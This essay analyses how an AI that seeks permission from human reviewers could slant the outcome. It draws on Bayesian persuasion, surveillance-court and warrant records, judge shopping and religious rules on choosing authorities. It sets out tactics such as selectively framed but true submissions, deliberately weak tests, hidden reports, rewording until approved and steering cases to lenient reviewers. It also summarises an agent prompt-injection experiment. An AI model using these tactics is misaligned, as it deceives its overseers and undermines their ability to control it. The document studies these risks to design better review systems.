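In the training example, reviewers allowed silence twice as often when the AI wrote "a rebuilt pump" as when it wrote "a pump that failed". Both phrases were true, so a rule against lying would not have prevented the difference. Here are two longer submissions about the excavator in which every sentence is accurate.

> *Lenient version.* The client is selling an excavator in good working order. A qualified mechanic rebuilt its hydraulic pump two years ago, and the machine has run without trouble since. The buyer, a building contractor, is free to inspect it and has not asked about its service history. An earlier ruling allows sellers to stay silent about a replaced fan belt. May the seller also stay silent about the service history of a working machine?

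> *Strict version.* The client is selling an excavator whose hydraulic pump, one of its most expensive parts, broke down two years ago. The owner had a mechanic rebuild the pump instead of buying a new one. The buyer does not know this and would probably offer less if told. An earlier ruling requires sellers to disclose flood damage, even after repairs. May the seller keep quiet about the breakdown?

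A reviewer who saw only the lenient version would probably allow silence, while one who saw only the strict version would probably refuse. The lenient version omits the breakdown, though an attentive reader might suspect one because the pump was rebuilt. The strict version omits the two years without trouble. The choice of precedent also matters, since a rebuilt pump looks minor compared with a flooded engine and serious compared with a fan belt.

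The two versions also differ in generality, which affects later cases as well as the present one. Permission to stay silent about "the service history of a working machine" would cover the wheel loader with the welded frame and nearly everything else the AI sells. A refusal about a rebuilt hydraulic pump would cover little besides other rebuilt pumps. So an AI that wants more freedom benefits from asking a broad question when it expects permission and a narrow one when it expects a refusal. Tax authorities limit this tactic by tying an advance ruling to the facts the taxpayer stated, but the taxpayer still decides how to state them.

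### A reviewer who knows that the evidence is slanted

A reviewer who knows that the AI wants permission can't correct for all this just by discounting what it writes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows why with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants the correct verdict. Both initially think the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor controls the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome, so the prosecutor cannot hide a bad result.

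Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

which is just enough to convict. The result is incriminating 60% of the time, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. The judge also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. It makes no difference, because convicting is still a reasonable response to each incriminating result.

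The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer. Suppose that out of 100 repaired machines, 30 are as reliable as if they had never broken down, and the other 70 are more likely to fail again. The reviewer allows silence if a machine is at least 50% likely to be reliable. The AI could pay a mechanic to open the pump, which would show whether the machine is reliable, but instead it runs each machine for half an hour. Every reliable machine passes this test, and so do 30 of the unreliable ones. The AI reports each result honestly.

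| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable machines | 30 | 0 |
| Unreliable machines | 30 | 40 |
| Ruling | Silence allowed | Disclosure required |

The AI gets permission for 60 machines, and half of those permissions are wrong. The evidence doesn't increase the number of correct rulings. The reviewer would have been right in 70 of the 100 cases by refusing every request without reading it, and is also right in 70 with the test (30 permissions and 40 refusals).

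How much the AI can gain depends on how sure the reviewer wants to be before granting permission. The reviewer's possible later beliefs must average to the starting belief, the same principle that Armstrong borrowed for values. If the starting belief is *p* and the reviewer grants permission at *t*, the AI does best when every favourable result leaves the reviewer at exactly *t* and every unfavourable one leaves them at zero. It then gets permission with probability *p*/*t*. If *p* is 0.3, that probability is 60% when *t* is 0.5, 40% when *t* is 0.75 and 33% when *t* is 0.9. A demanding reviewer therefore leaves the AI little to gain, but also refuses many honest requests when good evidence is hard to get.

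Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that the prosecutor has an advantage because the judge's action isn't proportional to the judge's belief. An unfavourable result doesn't hurt the prosecutor, since the judge was going to acquit anyway, while a favourable one changes the verdict. If a reviewer allowed silence on a share of sales equal to their confidence, the advantage would disappear. The half-hour test would produce silence on half the sales in 60% of cases and on none in the other 40%, for an average of 30%, and any other test would give the same average. But proportional rulings would be strange, and a precedent usually has to give a yes or a no.

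Precedent also keeps the chosen test in use. Once the reviewer has ruled that the AI may stay silent about machines that pass a half-hour run, the AI doesn't need to ask again, and nobody has a reason to reconsider whether half an hour was long enough.

Real reviewers are often worse off than the judge in this example. The judge knows exactly how often the investigation incriminates the innocent, whereas a reviewer who has never repaired a pump might take half an hour of smooth running as proof that a repair worked. The prosecutor also can't conceal anything, but an AI that writes its own submissions could order both tests and report only the one that went well.

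### When silence counts against the sender

Concealment can backfire, however. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a sender who can prove the facts will end up revealing them, even when they are unfavourable. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose a mechanic's report grades each repair from 1 to 5, with all grades equally common. The AI can attach the report to its submission but can't alter it, and the reviewer knows that the AI has it. An AI with a 5 will attach the report. A missing report therefore means a grade between 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average, so an AI with a 3 or a 4 will attach its report too. Now a missing report means a 1 or a 2, so an AI with a 2 does better to attach it. Only an AI with a 1 gains nothing by attaching it, so the reviewer can assume the worst when the report is missing, without investigating.

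The argument depends on the reviewer knowing what information the AI has. If only half of all repaired machines have a report, the reviewer can't tell an AI with no report from one that is hiding a report. The AI can then conceal grades 1 and 2. Of every 100 submissions, 50 concern machines without a report, whose average grade would be 3, and another 20 concern machines with a hidden 1 or 2. These 70 machines average about 2.6, so the reviewer should give that grade to any machine without a report. An AI with a 3 still attaches its report, but the worst machines receive a grade close to average. The reviewer also marks down honest sellers who never had a report, from 3 to 2.6.

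Hiding a report helps less as the reviewer becomes surer that one exists. If nine in ten machines have a report, hiding it helps only when the grade is 1, and the reviewer treats a machine presented without a report as having a grade of about 1.7.

This kind of inference is weakest in new kinds of cases, which is where people most need rulings. A reviewer who has seen many excavators knows to ask for the mechanic's report. In a new kind of case, nobody has yet worked out which facts matter, so the reviewer may not notice that one is missing. Assuming the worst about every missing fact isn't practical, because any description leaves out almost everything that is true of a case.

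### A court that hears only the government

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has faced this problem for decades. It rules on government requests for surveillance under a 1978 law. Its proceedings are normally ex parte, meaning the court hears only the government's side, because warning the targets would defeat the purpose of the surveillance. The judges depend on the government for the facts, including the technical details of how the surveillance works.

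In April 2011, the government asked the court to renew a programme for collecting foreigners' communications. On 2 May, it sent the court a letter of "clarification" about how the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted internet traffic. The NSA was collecting whole bundles of traffic, which could include messages that had nothing to do with any target. *The NSA Documents, Part II* (Wittes and Bateman, 2013) compares such a bundle to a snapshot of someone's inbox. The judges had understood that the NSA collected individual messages that were to or from a target or that mentioned one.

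Judge John Bates responded in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011 that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed "a substantial misrepresentation regarding the scope of a major collection program". The NSA had been collecting these bundles since before the court first approved the programme in 2008, and the court had relied on the government's description when it granted approvals in eight earlier cases.

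In one of the earlier incidents, the court found in March 2009 that it had misunderstood how the NSA used telephone records ever since it first authorised their collection in May 2006. The government had repeatedly assured the court that analysts searched the records only with terms that met a required standard, but analysts routinely used terms that didn't. The misunderstanding lasted almost three years despite an oversight regime that the court had ordered and the government had designed.

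Wittes and Bateman take a fairly favourable view of the 2011 episode. The government reported the problem itself, and the court then questioned the government for months, obtaining written answers and holding meetings and a hearing. The NSA manually reviewed a sample of what it had collected. Bates approved most of the request but found that the rules for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Constitution. He gave the government 30 days to correct the rules or stop the collection. The government amended the rules and the collection continued.

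The judges were therefore able to ask good questions once they knew there was something to ask about, but until then they had no reason to find the government's silence suspicious. The mistake spread, which is the worrying part for a system of precedent. The first approval rested on an inaccurate description, and later approvals relied on the same understanding of the facts.

In 2015, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which created a panel of outside advisers so that the court could hear from someone other than the government. The court must appoint an adviser when a request raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds this inappropriate. But many misleading submissions raise no such question. In 2016, the FBI began investigating possible links between Russia and Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and it applied to the court four times for permission to monitor Carter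 Page, a former campaign adviser. Fortune (2019) reported that the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, later found 17 "significant inaccuracies and omissions" in those applications.

The omissions tended to favour the FBI's case. According to the inspector general's report, as quoted in National Review, the investigators failed to pass significant information to the Justice Department, much of which contradicted or weakened the applications' claims. Yet Horowitz found no evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the surveillance. A one-sided description doesn't prove that anyone set out to deceive the court, since investigators who believe their own theory may leave out facts that don't fit it.

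Finding these omissions took far more work than any judge could put into an application. Horowitz's office (DOJ OIG, 2019) examined more than a million documents and conducted over 170 interviews. An outside adviser who saw only the applications would also have missed most of the omitted facts. To expose omissions, an opponent needs independent access to the evidence as well as permission to argue.

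The FBI already had a policy requiring agents to keep a Woods File of documents supporting the factual statements in an application. The inspector general later checked a sample of 29 applications and found 209 errors, plus another 209 statements that the files didn't adequately support, according to The Hill's *Report finds ‘significant lapse’ in FBI’s management of surveillance warrants*. Among thousands of applications from 2015 to 2020, 183 Woods Files were missing or incomplete. These totals don't separate trivial slips from errors that might have changed a decision. Even a perfect Woods File would only guard against unsupported statements, not omitted facts, so a similar rule for AI submissions would accept both descriptions of the excavator.

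### Three minutes for a search warrant

Surveillance applications get unusually close attention, so ordinary search warrants are a better guide to what happens when one side writes many requests and busy people rule on them. In *Unwarranted Warrants* (2025), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley analysed 33,465 warrant applications that Utah police officers submitted electronically between March 2017 and January 2020.

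The officer picks a template and fills in the facts, the place to search and a description of the officer's own qualifications, which users call the "Hero Statement". The software then alerts the judge on duty and records when the judge opens the application and when the judge decides. The researchers believe no other state records these times. Nobody represents the person whose home or phone the police want to search.

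Judges approved 93% of warrant applications on the first attempt and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and more than a tenth took a minute or less. Given the length of the documents, the researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved. Electronic filing probably doesn't explain the short reviews, since an older study, which de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, observed 84 warrant proceedings in person and found a median of two minutes and twelve seconds.

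The median refusal took six minutes and 54 seconds, compared with two minutes and 50 seconds for the median approval. Part of the reason may be that hard cases need more thought. But the software also prompts judges for a reason when they refuse, while judges who approve send back a mostly prefilled warrant. A system of precedent should avoid making permission easier to give than refusal in this way, especially since the reasons for a permission help later readers see how far it goes.

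The Utah Judiciary disputes the study. It told KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026) that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that by its own figures judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. Half of all reviews could still take less than three minutes, because a few very long reviews raise an average a great deal and hardly affect a median. The researchers' own average was almost 23 minutes, or about nine once they removed 17 extreme cases. Comparing averages can't settle the complaint about inaccurate data.

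A high approval rate doesn't show that judges are careless, either, because officers learn what judges require and may seldom submit a weak application. De Figueiredo and colleagues had no independent measure of how many applications deserved approval, and they accept that good preparation explains much of the result. They also read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants. As they had expected, most seemed justified, but several had very thin grounds or were too vague about what the police could search.

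The same uncertainty would arise with an AI that gets permission 98% of the time. It could have reached that rate by learning to ask only when permission is appropriate or by learning which descriptions reviewers approve.

Resubmissions could reveal more about how much the description matters. In Utah, about 10% of first submissions failed because the judge refused them or the officer withdrew them. Officers resubmitted and won approval for about 70% of these, and one application was submitted seventeen times. Some officers must have added evidence, as they are supposed to, but others may only have improved the wording. The researchers couldn't tell which, because the state's courts don't keep the text of refused applications. If a store of rulings kept only successful submissions, an AI could reword a request until someone approved it, and later readers would see a precedent with no sign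 of the earlier refusals.

### Showing the reviewer more

People who supervise AI agents usually have less information than a Utah judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask users to approve individual actions while the agent works. A single programming task can trigger dozens of these requests, and users who get so many tend to approve them without much thought.

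Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much better people decide when they see more of the case. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. Everything in the request is accurate, but it omits the one fact that matters, which is that the file contains the raw invoices.

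Eighty volunteers recruited through social media each saw one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. Everyone made 12 decisions, half about legitimate requests and half about requests that broke the user's instructions. The simplest screen had a short description of the agent's next action. The second added the exact details of that action, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. People still had to judge for themselves whether this broke the instructions.

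| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | Legitimate requests approved, of 120 | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 | 110 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 52 | 108 | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 39 | 105 | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 29 | 103 | 33 seconds |

People approved more than half of the unsafe requests when they saw the short description, but only about a quarter when they saw the fullest screen. They also approved seven fewer legitimate requests with the fullest screen, so part of the improvement may have come from people being more cautious in general. But unsafe approvals fell by 37, far more than that much extra caution would explain.

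Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from extra facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 27 when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 10 when the same facts were better organised. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the organised screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log. The plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organising the facts may have made no difference. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the two screens did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

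The loss of legitimate approvals would matter more outside the experiment, where unsafe requests are rarer. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe and people decided at the same rates, then out of 10,000 requests the fullest screen would prevent about 31 of the 100 possible unsafe approvals and block about 578 additional legitimate requests. In practice, people who almost never see an unsafe request would probably stop looking for one, as Hossain and colleagues warn. The volunteers, by contrast, knew they were there to review requests and made only 12 decisions each.

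Another important difference between this experiment and an AI that writes its own submissions is that the facts on the two fullest screens came from a trusted recorder, which logs what the agent does rather than what it says it did. This partly restores the condition that makes unravelling work, because the reviewer can see what the AI has read. If the log showed that the AI had opened the mechanic's invoice for the excavator, a reviewer could ask why the submission didn't mention the breakdown. But the log would contain nothing about an invoice that the AI never opened, and an AI that wants permission has a reason not to open it.

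## What can be gained by choosing the judge?

An AI could describe the excavator fully and fairly and still get the answer it wants by choosing who reads the description. Lawyers call it forum shopping when someone chooses the court or authority they expect to rule their way. Judge shopping is a narrower form. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024) explain in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* that a judge shopper wants a particular judge, while other forum shoppers want a court's juries or local procedures. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, compares a plaintiff who picks a friendly court to a prosecutor who strikes some jurors from a random pool, and a plaintiff who picks the judge to a prosecutor who puts jurors on the panel.

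Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of allowing a certain act, independently of the others. If the system assigns the reviewer at random, the AI gets permission 30% of the time. If the AI can predict each reviewer's answer and choose among them, it fails only when all five would refuse:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 1 − 0.168 = 0.832

Choosing the judge raises the AI's chance of permission to about 83%. An AI that can't predict any judge's answer does equally well if it is allowed to keep asking judges until one agrees.

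| Chance that each reviewer permits the act | Permission under random assignment | Permission with a choice of five | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 4.5 times |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 70% | 99.8% | 1.4 times |

Choosing the reviewer raises the AI's chance of approval by the largest proportion when nearly every reviewer would refuse the request. The AI would gain nothing from this choice if the five reviewers always agreed, as the parents do in one version of the career example.

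### Patent suits in Waco

The US federal courts have 94 districts, many of them split into divisions. Nearly all districts assign cases by some kind of lottery, but the lottery often covers only the division where the plaintiff files. If that division has only one judge, the plaintiff knows before filing who will hear the case.

In September 2018, Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the only district judge in Waco, Texas. The court there had been receiving about one patent suit a month. Albright made it known that he welcomed patent cases, and by 2021 a quarter of all US patent suits were filed in Waco. Part of the attraction was his timetable. A company accused of infringing a patent can ask the Patent Office to reconsider whether the patent is valid. That review takes about 18 months, and the Office often declines to do it if a trial will come first. Albright's standard schedule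 also led to a trial in about 18 months, so a patent owner could avoid a review of a weak patent simply by suing in Waco.

On 25 July 2022, the district's chief judge ordered that new Waco patent cases be randomly assigned among twelve judges. Albright's share fell from 100% to an average of 11%. Ganglmair and colleagues compared the district with other federal districts over the same period and estimated that the order reduced new patent suits by nearly 54 a month, or 71%, from an average of 76. The law, the juries and the courthouse had not changed, so most of these plaintiffs had evidently chosen to file there because of the judge.

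Most of the patent owners who had sued in Waco stopped suing there, and the researchers saw no clear sign up to October 2023 that these owners were suing elsewhere. The owners who left tended to hold patents that were valuable but unlikely to survive a serious challenge. This fits the arithmetic, since weak claims gain the most from a choice of judge. Two of the three researchers had funding from a technology industry association, which may have an interest in the result, but the fall in filings is too large and sudden to depend much on their choice of method.

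Even after the order, a suit "related" to an earlier one, because the same owner was asserting the same patent, still went to the judge who had the earlier case. Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Still Tops Patent Venues, Even After Cases Randomized* counted 308 patent cases in the district in the period after the order, and Albright received 127 of them (41%). Ganglmair and colleagues left related cases out of their figures. Courts keep related cases together to save work, and a system of precedent would have the same reason to send follow-up questions to the reviewer who answered the original question. An AI with one lenient ruling from reviewer A could then keep returning to A by presenting each new question as a follow-up.

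Randomly assigning judges in one court also left plaintiffs free to file in others. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) reports that by April 2026 patent plaintiffs had moved to another federal division in Texas and were flooding it with cases. The earlier study's data ended too soon to show this.

Random assignment might deter an AI less than it deterred patent owners. Lawsuits are expensive, so an 11% chance of getting their preferred judge was too low for most patent owners, but submitting a question takes an AI almost no money or effort. If the AI could withdraw a question after learning who had received it and then resubmit it with the same 11% chance, it would reach its preferred reviewer after about nine attempts on average.

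### Suits against federal policy

Single-judge divisions matter more when one ruling can stop a policy nationwide. Patently-O's *The Judicial Conference and Its Random Assignment "Policy"* (2024) describes how Republican state attorneys general have filed many challenges to federal policy on abortion, guns and immigration in such divisions in Texas. In Amarillo, every case went to Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, who suspended approval of the abortion drug mifepristone.

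In March 2024, the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, called for judges to be assigned by district-wide lottery in civil suits that seek to block or compel state or federal action. The committee behind the policy reasoned, according to U.S. Courts, that holding a trial at the nearest courthouse matters less when the ruling may affect a whole state or the nation. The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* suggests several methods, including a lottery for certain types of case and sharing cases between a single-judge division and its neighbours.

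Districts were free to decline the guidance. The judges of the Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, met and agreed to change nothing, according to a letter from Chief Judge David Godbey quoted in WHDH's *Texas federal court district rebuffs effort to curb judge shopping tactic*. Godbey has cited the district's size and the logistics of random assignment, KERA News (2024) reported. Senator Chuck Schumer replied that the guidance should be easier to apply because it covers only some civil cases. At the end of that year, the district moved further from random assignment by giving a single judge all the cases in three of its divisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sole Judge to Hear All Cases in Three North Texas Divisions* (2025).

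The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas was still assigning cases by division in September 2026, when KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy decisions* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had also begun to file there. Under the court's *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026), Judge O'Connor receives 5% of the civil cases filed in Dallas. Because cases are assigned by division, a plaintiff can be certain of getting him by filing in Wichita Falls instead.

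Daniel and Alex Klerman measured forum shopping and judge shopping in challenges to immigration policy under Presidents Biden and Trump. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shop for courts, but only conservatives shop for judges. The Brennan Center attributes this partly to opportunity, because most single-judge divisions currently have conservative judges. The Klermans conclude from limited evidence that the 2024 policy hasn't curbed either practice, and they recommend a nationwide lottery for cases of national importance. Waco and northern Texas differ mainly in who had to act. In Waco, the chief judge's binding order changed the odds at once. The 2024 policy was only a recommendation, so in northern Texas the decision stayed with the judges whose cases it would redistribute.

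### Reviewers who want more work

Judges may also change their behaviour to attract cases. Klerman and Reilly (2016), in *Forum Selling*, consider this the main harm of forum shopping. Most judges don't want a heavier workload, but a few want the prestige of important cases or the business that litigation brings to their town. Because the plaintiff chooses the court, a judge can attract cases by favouring plaintiffs. A few such judges are enough to affect a whole field of law, because the cases come to them. In 2014, the Eastern District of Texas, which has no major city or technology firm, received more than a quarter of all US patent suits.

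Bankruptcy is a more disputed example. A large company can choose among several courts when it files, and its managers and lawyers usually make the choice. Klerman and Reilly draw on the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who found that Delaware's bankruptcy court went from hearing no large cases in the 1980s to 87% of them by the end of 1996. The court worked quickly and tended to approve what the company proposed, including high fees for the lawyers. When a visiting judge departed from local practices, the court reassigned the case. Of the large companies that reorganised in Delaware between 1991 and 1996, 54% failed again within five years, compared with 31% in New York and 14% elsewhere. Delaware's defenders reply that companies likely to fail anyway preferred its cheaper and faster procedure, which would explain at least some of the gap.

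The system for disputes over internet domain names is closer to a panel of paid reviewers. A trademark owner who objects to a domain name chooses and pays a company to handle the dispute, and the company normally chooses the arbitrator. Early studies found that trademark owners won more often at the two companies that came to dominate the market. A third company, where they won less often, closed in under two years. The companies' lists of arbitrators were much the same, but arbitrators who usually sided with trademark owners received more cases. A later statistical study credited the leading companies' success to efficiency, and Klerman and Reilly admit that they can't fully reconcile its finding with the earlier ones.

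If the arbitrator studies are right, the overall pattern of rulings can change without any reviewer changing their mind. Suppose five reviewers consistently permit 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of requests. With equal shares of the work, they permit 30% overall. If the AI instead scales each reviewer's current share every month in proportion to how often they said yes, then after five months the overall rate is 46%, and the most lenient reviewer handles about 70% of the submissions.

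Reviewers who notice the pattern may also adapt to it, especially if they are paid per ruling. Fixed pay would help, but Paul Gugliuzza and Jonas Anderson point out that federal judges compete for cases despite fixed salaries and jobs for life. Career prospects could have a similar effect. *Are Trump Judges Different?* (Klerman, 2026) found that Trump's appointees to the lower courts were twice as likely as other Republican presidents' appointees to vote for the government in cases about the second Trump administration's immigration policies. Judges aged 55 or younger accounted for almost all of the difference between Trump's appointees and other judges. Klerman suggests that they may be hoping for promotion, though younger judges could differ in other ways too. A company that promotes the reviewers who delay its AI least would give its staff the same career motive to rule in the AI's favor.

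Assigning reviewers by lottery prevents the AI from rewarding a reviewer with work, but it can't correct a bias that most of the reviewers share. For this reason, Klerman and Reilly doubted that random assignment would do much to stop courts from competing for patent suits. Delaware's federal district court had only four judges and had always assigned cases at random, yet it still competed for patent cases. Random assignment worked better in Waco because Judge Albright differed from the other judges in the lottery.

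### Suits that nobody opposes

Plaintiffs usually shop for a ruling that will bind someone else, who has reason to object. An AI that picks its own reviewer is choosing who will bind it, so there may be nobody to object.

Two recent Texas cases come close to this. In June 2025, the federal government sued Texas in Wichita Falls over a state law that let some undocumented students pay the lower tuition charged to residents. Texas agreed the same day that the law was invalid, and O'Connor barred the state from enforcing it. The legal scholar Steve Vladeck argues in *Bonus 155* that federal courts have no power to decide such collusive suits. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Texas* records that student groups asked to defend the law, but only after the judgment.

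A year later, the two sides swapped roles. Texas sued the Justice Department over a Biden-era rule that let immigration judges shelve deportation cases indefinitely. Texas filed its complaint at 1:51 p.m., the two sides jointly asked for an order against the rule at 2:59, and O'Connor granted much of what they wanted at 6:29. According to Talking Points Memo's *Paxton, the DOJ, and a Friendly Judge Took Five Hours to Box in Future Presidents*, the order forbids future administrations to issue such a rule unless a statute expressly allows it. The law professor Monica Haymond told the site that a decision like this can stand because there is no opponent to appeal it.

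The Justice Department accepted a constraint that suited its current leaders and will mostly restrict their successors. An AI could do the same if later models inherit its precedents. By taking every question to reviewer B, who is strict, it could commit those models to rules that most reviewers would reject.

### Asking a second rabbi

Religious authorities have long dealt with people who choose who will rule on their conduct. Observant Jews ask a sage practical questions, such as whether they may eat a particular piece of meat. The Talmud (*Avodah Zarah*) says that someone who has asked one sage and been told that a thing is forbidden may not ask another sage who will permit it. Some commentators explained this rule as respect for the first sage. Others held that by asking the question, people accept the answer, so the thing is now forbidden to them.

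In the example of five reviewers, this rule brings the chance of permission back down from 83% to 30%, provided that the AI doesn't know whom to ask first. An AI that can predict the answers will go straight to a permissive reviewer and never need a second opinion. The rule also lets mistaken refusals stand. Moses Isserles, a sixteenth-century Polish rabbi, recorded a milder version, under which people may ask a second sage if they tell him that the first one forbade the thing. The second sage may not permit it merely because he would weigh the arguments differently, but he may correct a clear error or try to persuade his colleague to retract. An AI could appeal against a strict ruling in the same way, as long as the second reviewer always saw the first refusal.

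Another Talmudic passage concerns people who choose a different authority for each question. The schools of Hillel and Shammai disagreed on many laws. The tractate *Eruvin* says that anyone who adopts the lenient rulings of both schools is wicked, and requires people to follow one school in both its lenient and its strict rulings. This rule limits even an AI that can predict every answer. If each of five reviewers independently permits 30% of acts, an AI that can choose a reviewer for each act gets permission for 83% of them. If it has to keep the same reviewer for everything, it gets 30%. If some reviewers are more lenient overall, it can still gain by picking one of them.

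Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, and a believer can ask a jurist of any of them for a fatwa, a legal opinion that is usually non-binding. Many jurists condemned seeking out the easiest opinion on every point. The fourteenth-century scholar al-Shatibi argued that this defeats the purpose of religious law, which is to stop people from merely following their desires. Combining schools can even produce conduct that neither accepts. In washing before prayer, the Shafi'i school requires wiping only a small part of the head, while the Hanafi school requires a quarter. The Shafi'i school also requires a man to wash again if he touches a woman outside his close family, but the Hanafi school doesn't. A man who wipes a few hairs, touches such a woman and then prays without washing again has followed a recognised opinion at each step, but both schools consider his prayer invalid.

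An AI could combine rulings in this way too. Suppose reviewer A lets the seller stay silent about old repairs because the buyer can inspect the machine, and reviewer C lets the seller refuse inspections because the seller discloses every known repair. An AI that relied on both rulings could hide the repair and refuse the inspection, even though each ruling depended on a protection that the other removed.

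Some jurists defended the freedom to choose. The fifteenth-century Hanafi scholar Ibn al-Humam saw nothing in reason or revelation against taking the easier view, and the freedom has relieved hardship. Under the traditional Hanafi rule, a woman whose husband disappeared could not remarry until he would probably have died of old age. The Maliki school let her remarry after applying to a judge and waiting four years. In the twentieth century, lawmakers in several countries where the Hanafi school prevailed, including British India in 1939, adopted Maliki rules on divorce. Their legislation was public and applied to everyone, whereas al-Shatibi had in mind a person who chooses privately, one question at a time.

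### Pascal and the probable opinion

Catholic theologians argued over how much support a lenient opinion needs before a person may act on it. In 1577, the Spanish theologian Bartolomé de Medina wrote that people may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. "Probable" here meant supported by good reasons or respected authorities, so two contradictory opinions could both be probable. This doctrine, called probabilism, spread widely, particularly among the Jesuits. Some supporters held that one serious author was enough to make an opinion probable.

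Blaise Pascal attacked the doctrine in the *Provincial Letters* of 1656 and 1657, where a Jesuit cheerfully explains that a single learned doctor can make an opinion safe to follow, and that a confessor who disagrees must still absolve a penitent who relied on it. In terms of the arithmetic above, Pascal's objection is that with hundreds of authors in print, almost any act will have one who permits it, so requiring an authority hardly constrains anyone.

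Probabilists had a serious defence. They argued that a truly doubtful law hasn't been made known well enough to bind anybody. Ordinary people also can't weigh every argument among theologians, and if they always had to follow the stricter or likelier view, an anxious or severe confessor could forbid them things the Church never had.

The Church rejected the extremes on both sides. It placed the *Provincial Letters* on its list of forbidden books in 1657. Pope Alexander VII then condemned a series of lax propositions in 1665 and 1666, including the claim that a modern author's opinion counts as probable until Rome rejects it. In 1679, Innocent XI condemned 65 more, including the claim that even slight probability is enough to act on. These condemnations raised the standard that a permissive opinion had to meet, but neither pope condemned probabilism itself, so people could still choose among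 the opinions that met the standard. A system of precedent could likewise require permission from, say, three of five reviewers instead of just one. If each reviewer independently permits an act 30% of the time, a majority will permit it only 16% of the time.

### Four lawyers and a war

Governments also choose among legal advisers. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a US president to end American involvement in "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises it. The United States began air strikes in Libya in March 2011, and the 60 days ran out on 20 May without congressional approval. President Obama continued the operation.

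The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel normally settles such legal questions for the executive branch. A president may overrule it but very rarely does. That June, The New York Times reported that Caroline Krass, the office's acting head, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's top lawyer, had thought the operation counted as hostilities. Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, thought it didn't. Obama accepted Bauer and Koh's view. According to the newspaper, the White House had gathered the lawyers' opinions itself and presented them to the president. Normally, the Office of Legal Counsel would have collected the agencies' views and issued a decision.

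Koh publicly defended the decision before a Senate committee, arguing that the mission was limited, that American forces faced little danger and that the conflict was unlikely to escalate. The statute doesn't define "hostilities", and the president is responsible for the executive branch's legal position, so the decision was not plainly unlawful. But the 60-day limit was meant to restrain the president, and he chose which reading to follow after learning what each would require. Four respected lawyers were evenly divided, so he could point to competent support for either answer. An AI would have the same advantage if it consulted several reviewers informally and asked for a formal ruling only from one who agreed with it, and the record would contain only the approval.

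### When the asker should choose

Choosing the judge can put a case before someone who knows the subject. Patent cases are technical and most judges dislike them, according to *Patent Lawyers* (Curriden, 2022), which covers lawyers who called the Waco order unfair and misguided. Those lawyers had lost a judge who knew the field and wanted the work. Similarly, a reviewer who has repaired hydraulic pumps will give a better ruling on the excavator than one who has never seen a pump. The AI may know who has that experience, and it may need an answer before the buyer leaves.

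Klerman and Reilly accept that competition for cases can improve courts when both sides choose the court. Two companies signing a contract often agree which court will hear any dispute. Neither knows yet who will sue whom, so both want a court that is competent and fair. New York attracts such contracts with expert judges and efficient procedures. Some bankruptcy scholars have proposed that companies name their bankruptcy court while they are still healthy. Lenders could then charge more if a company picked a court that favours managers.

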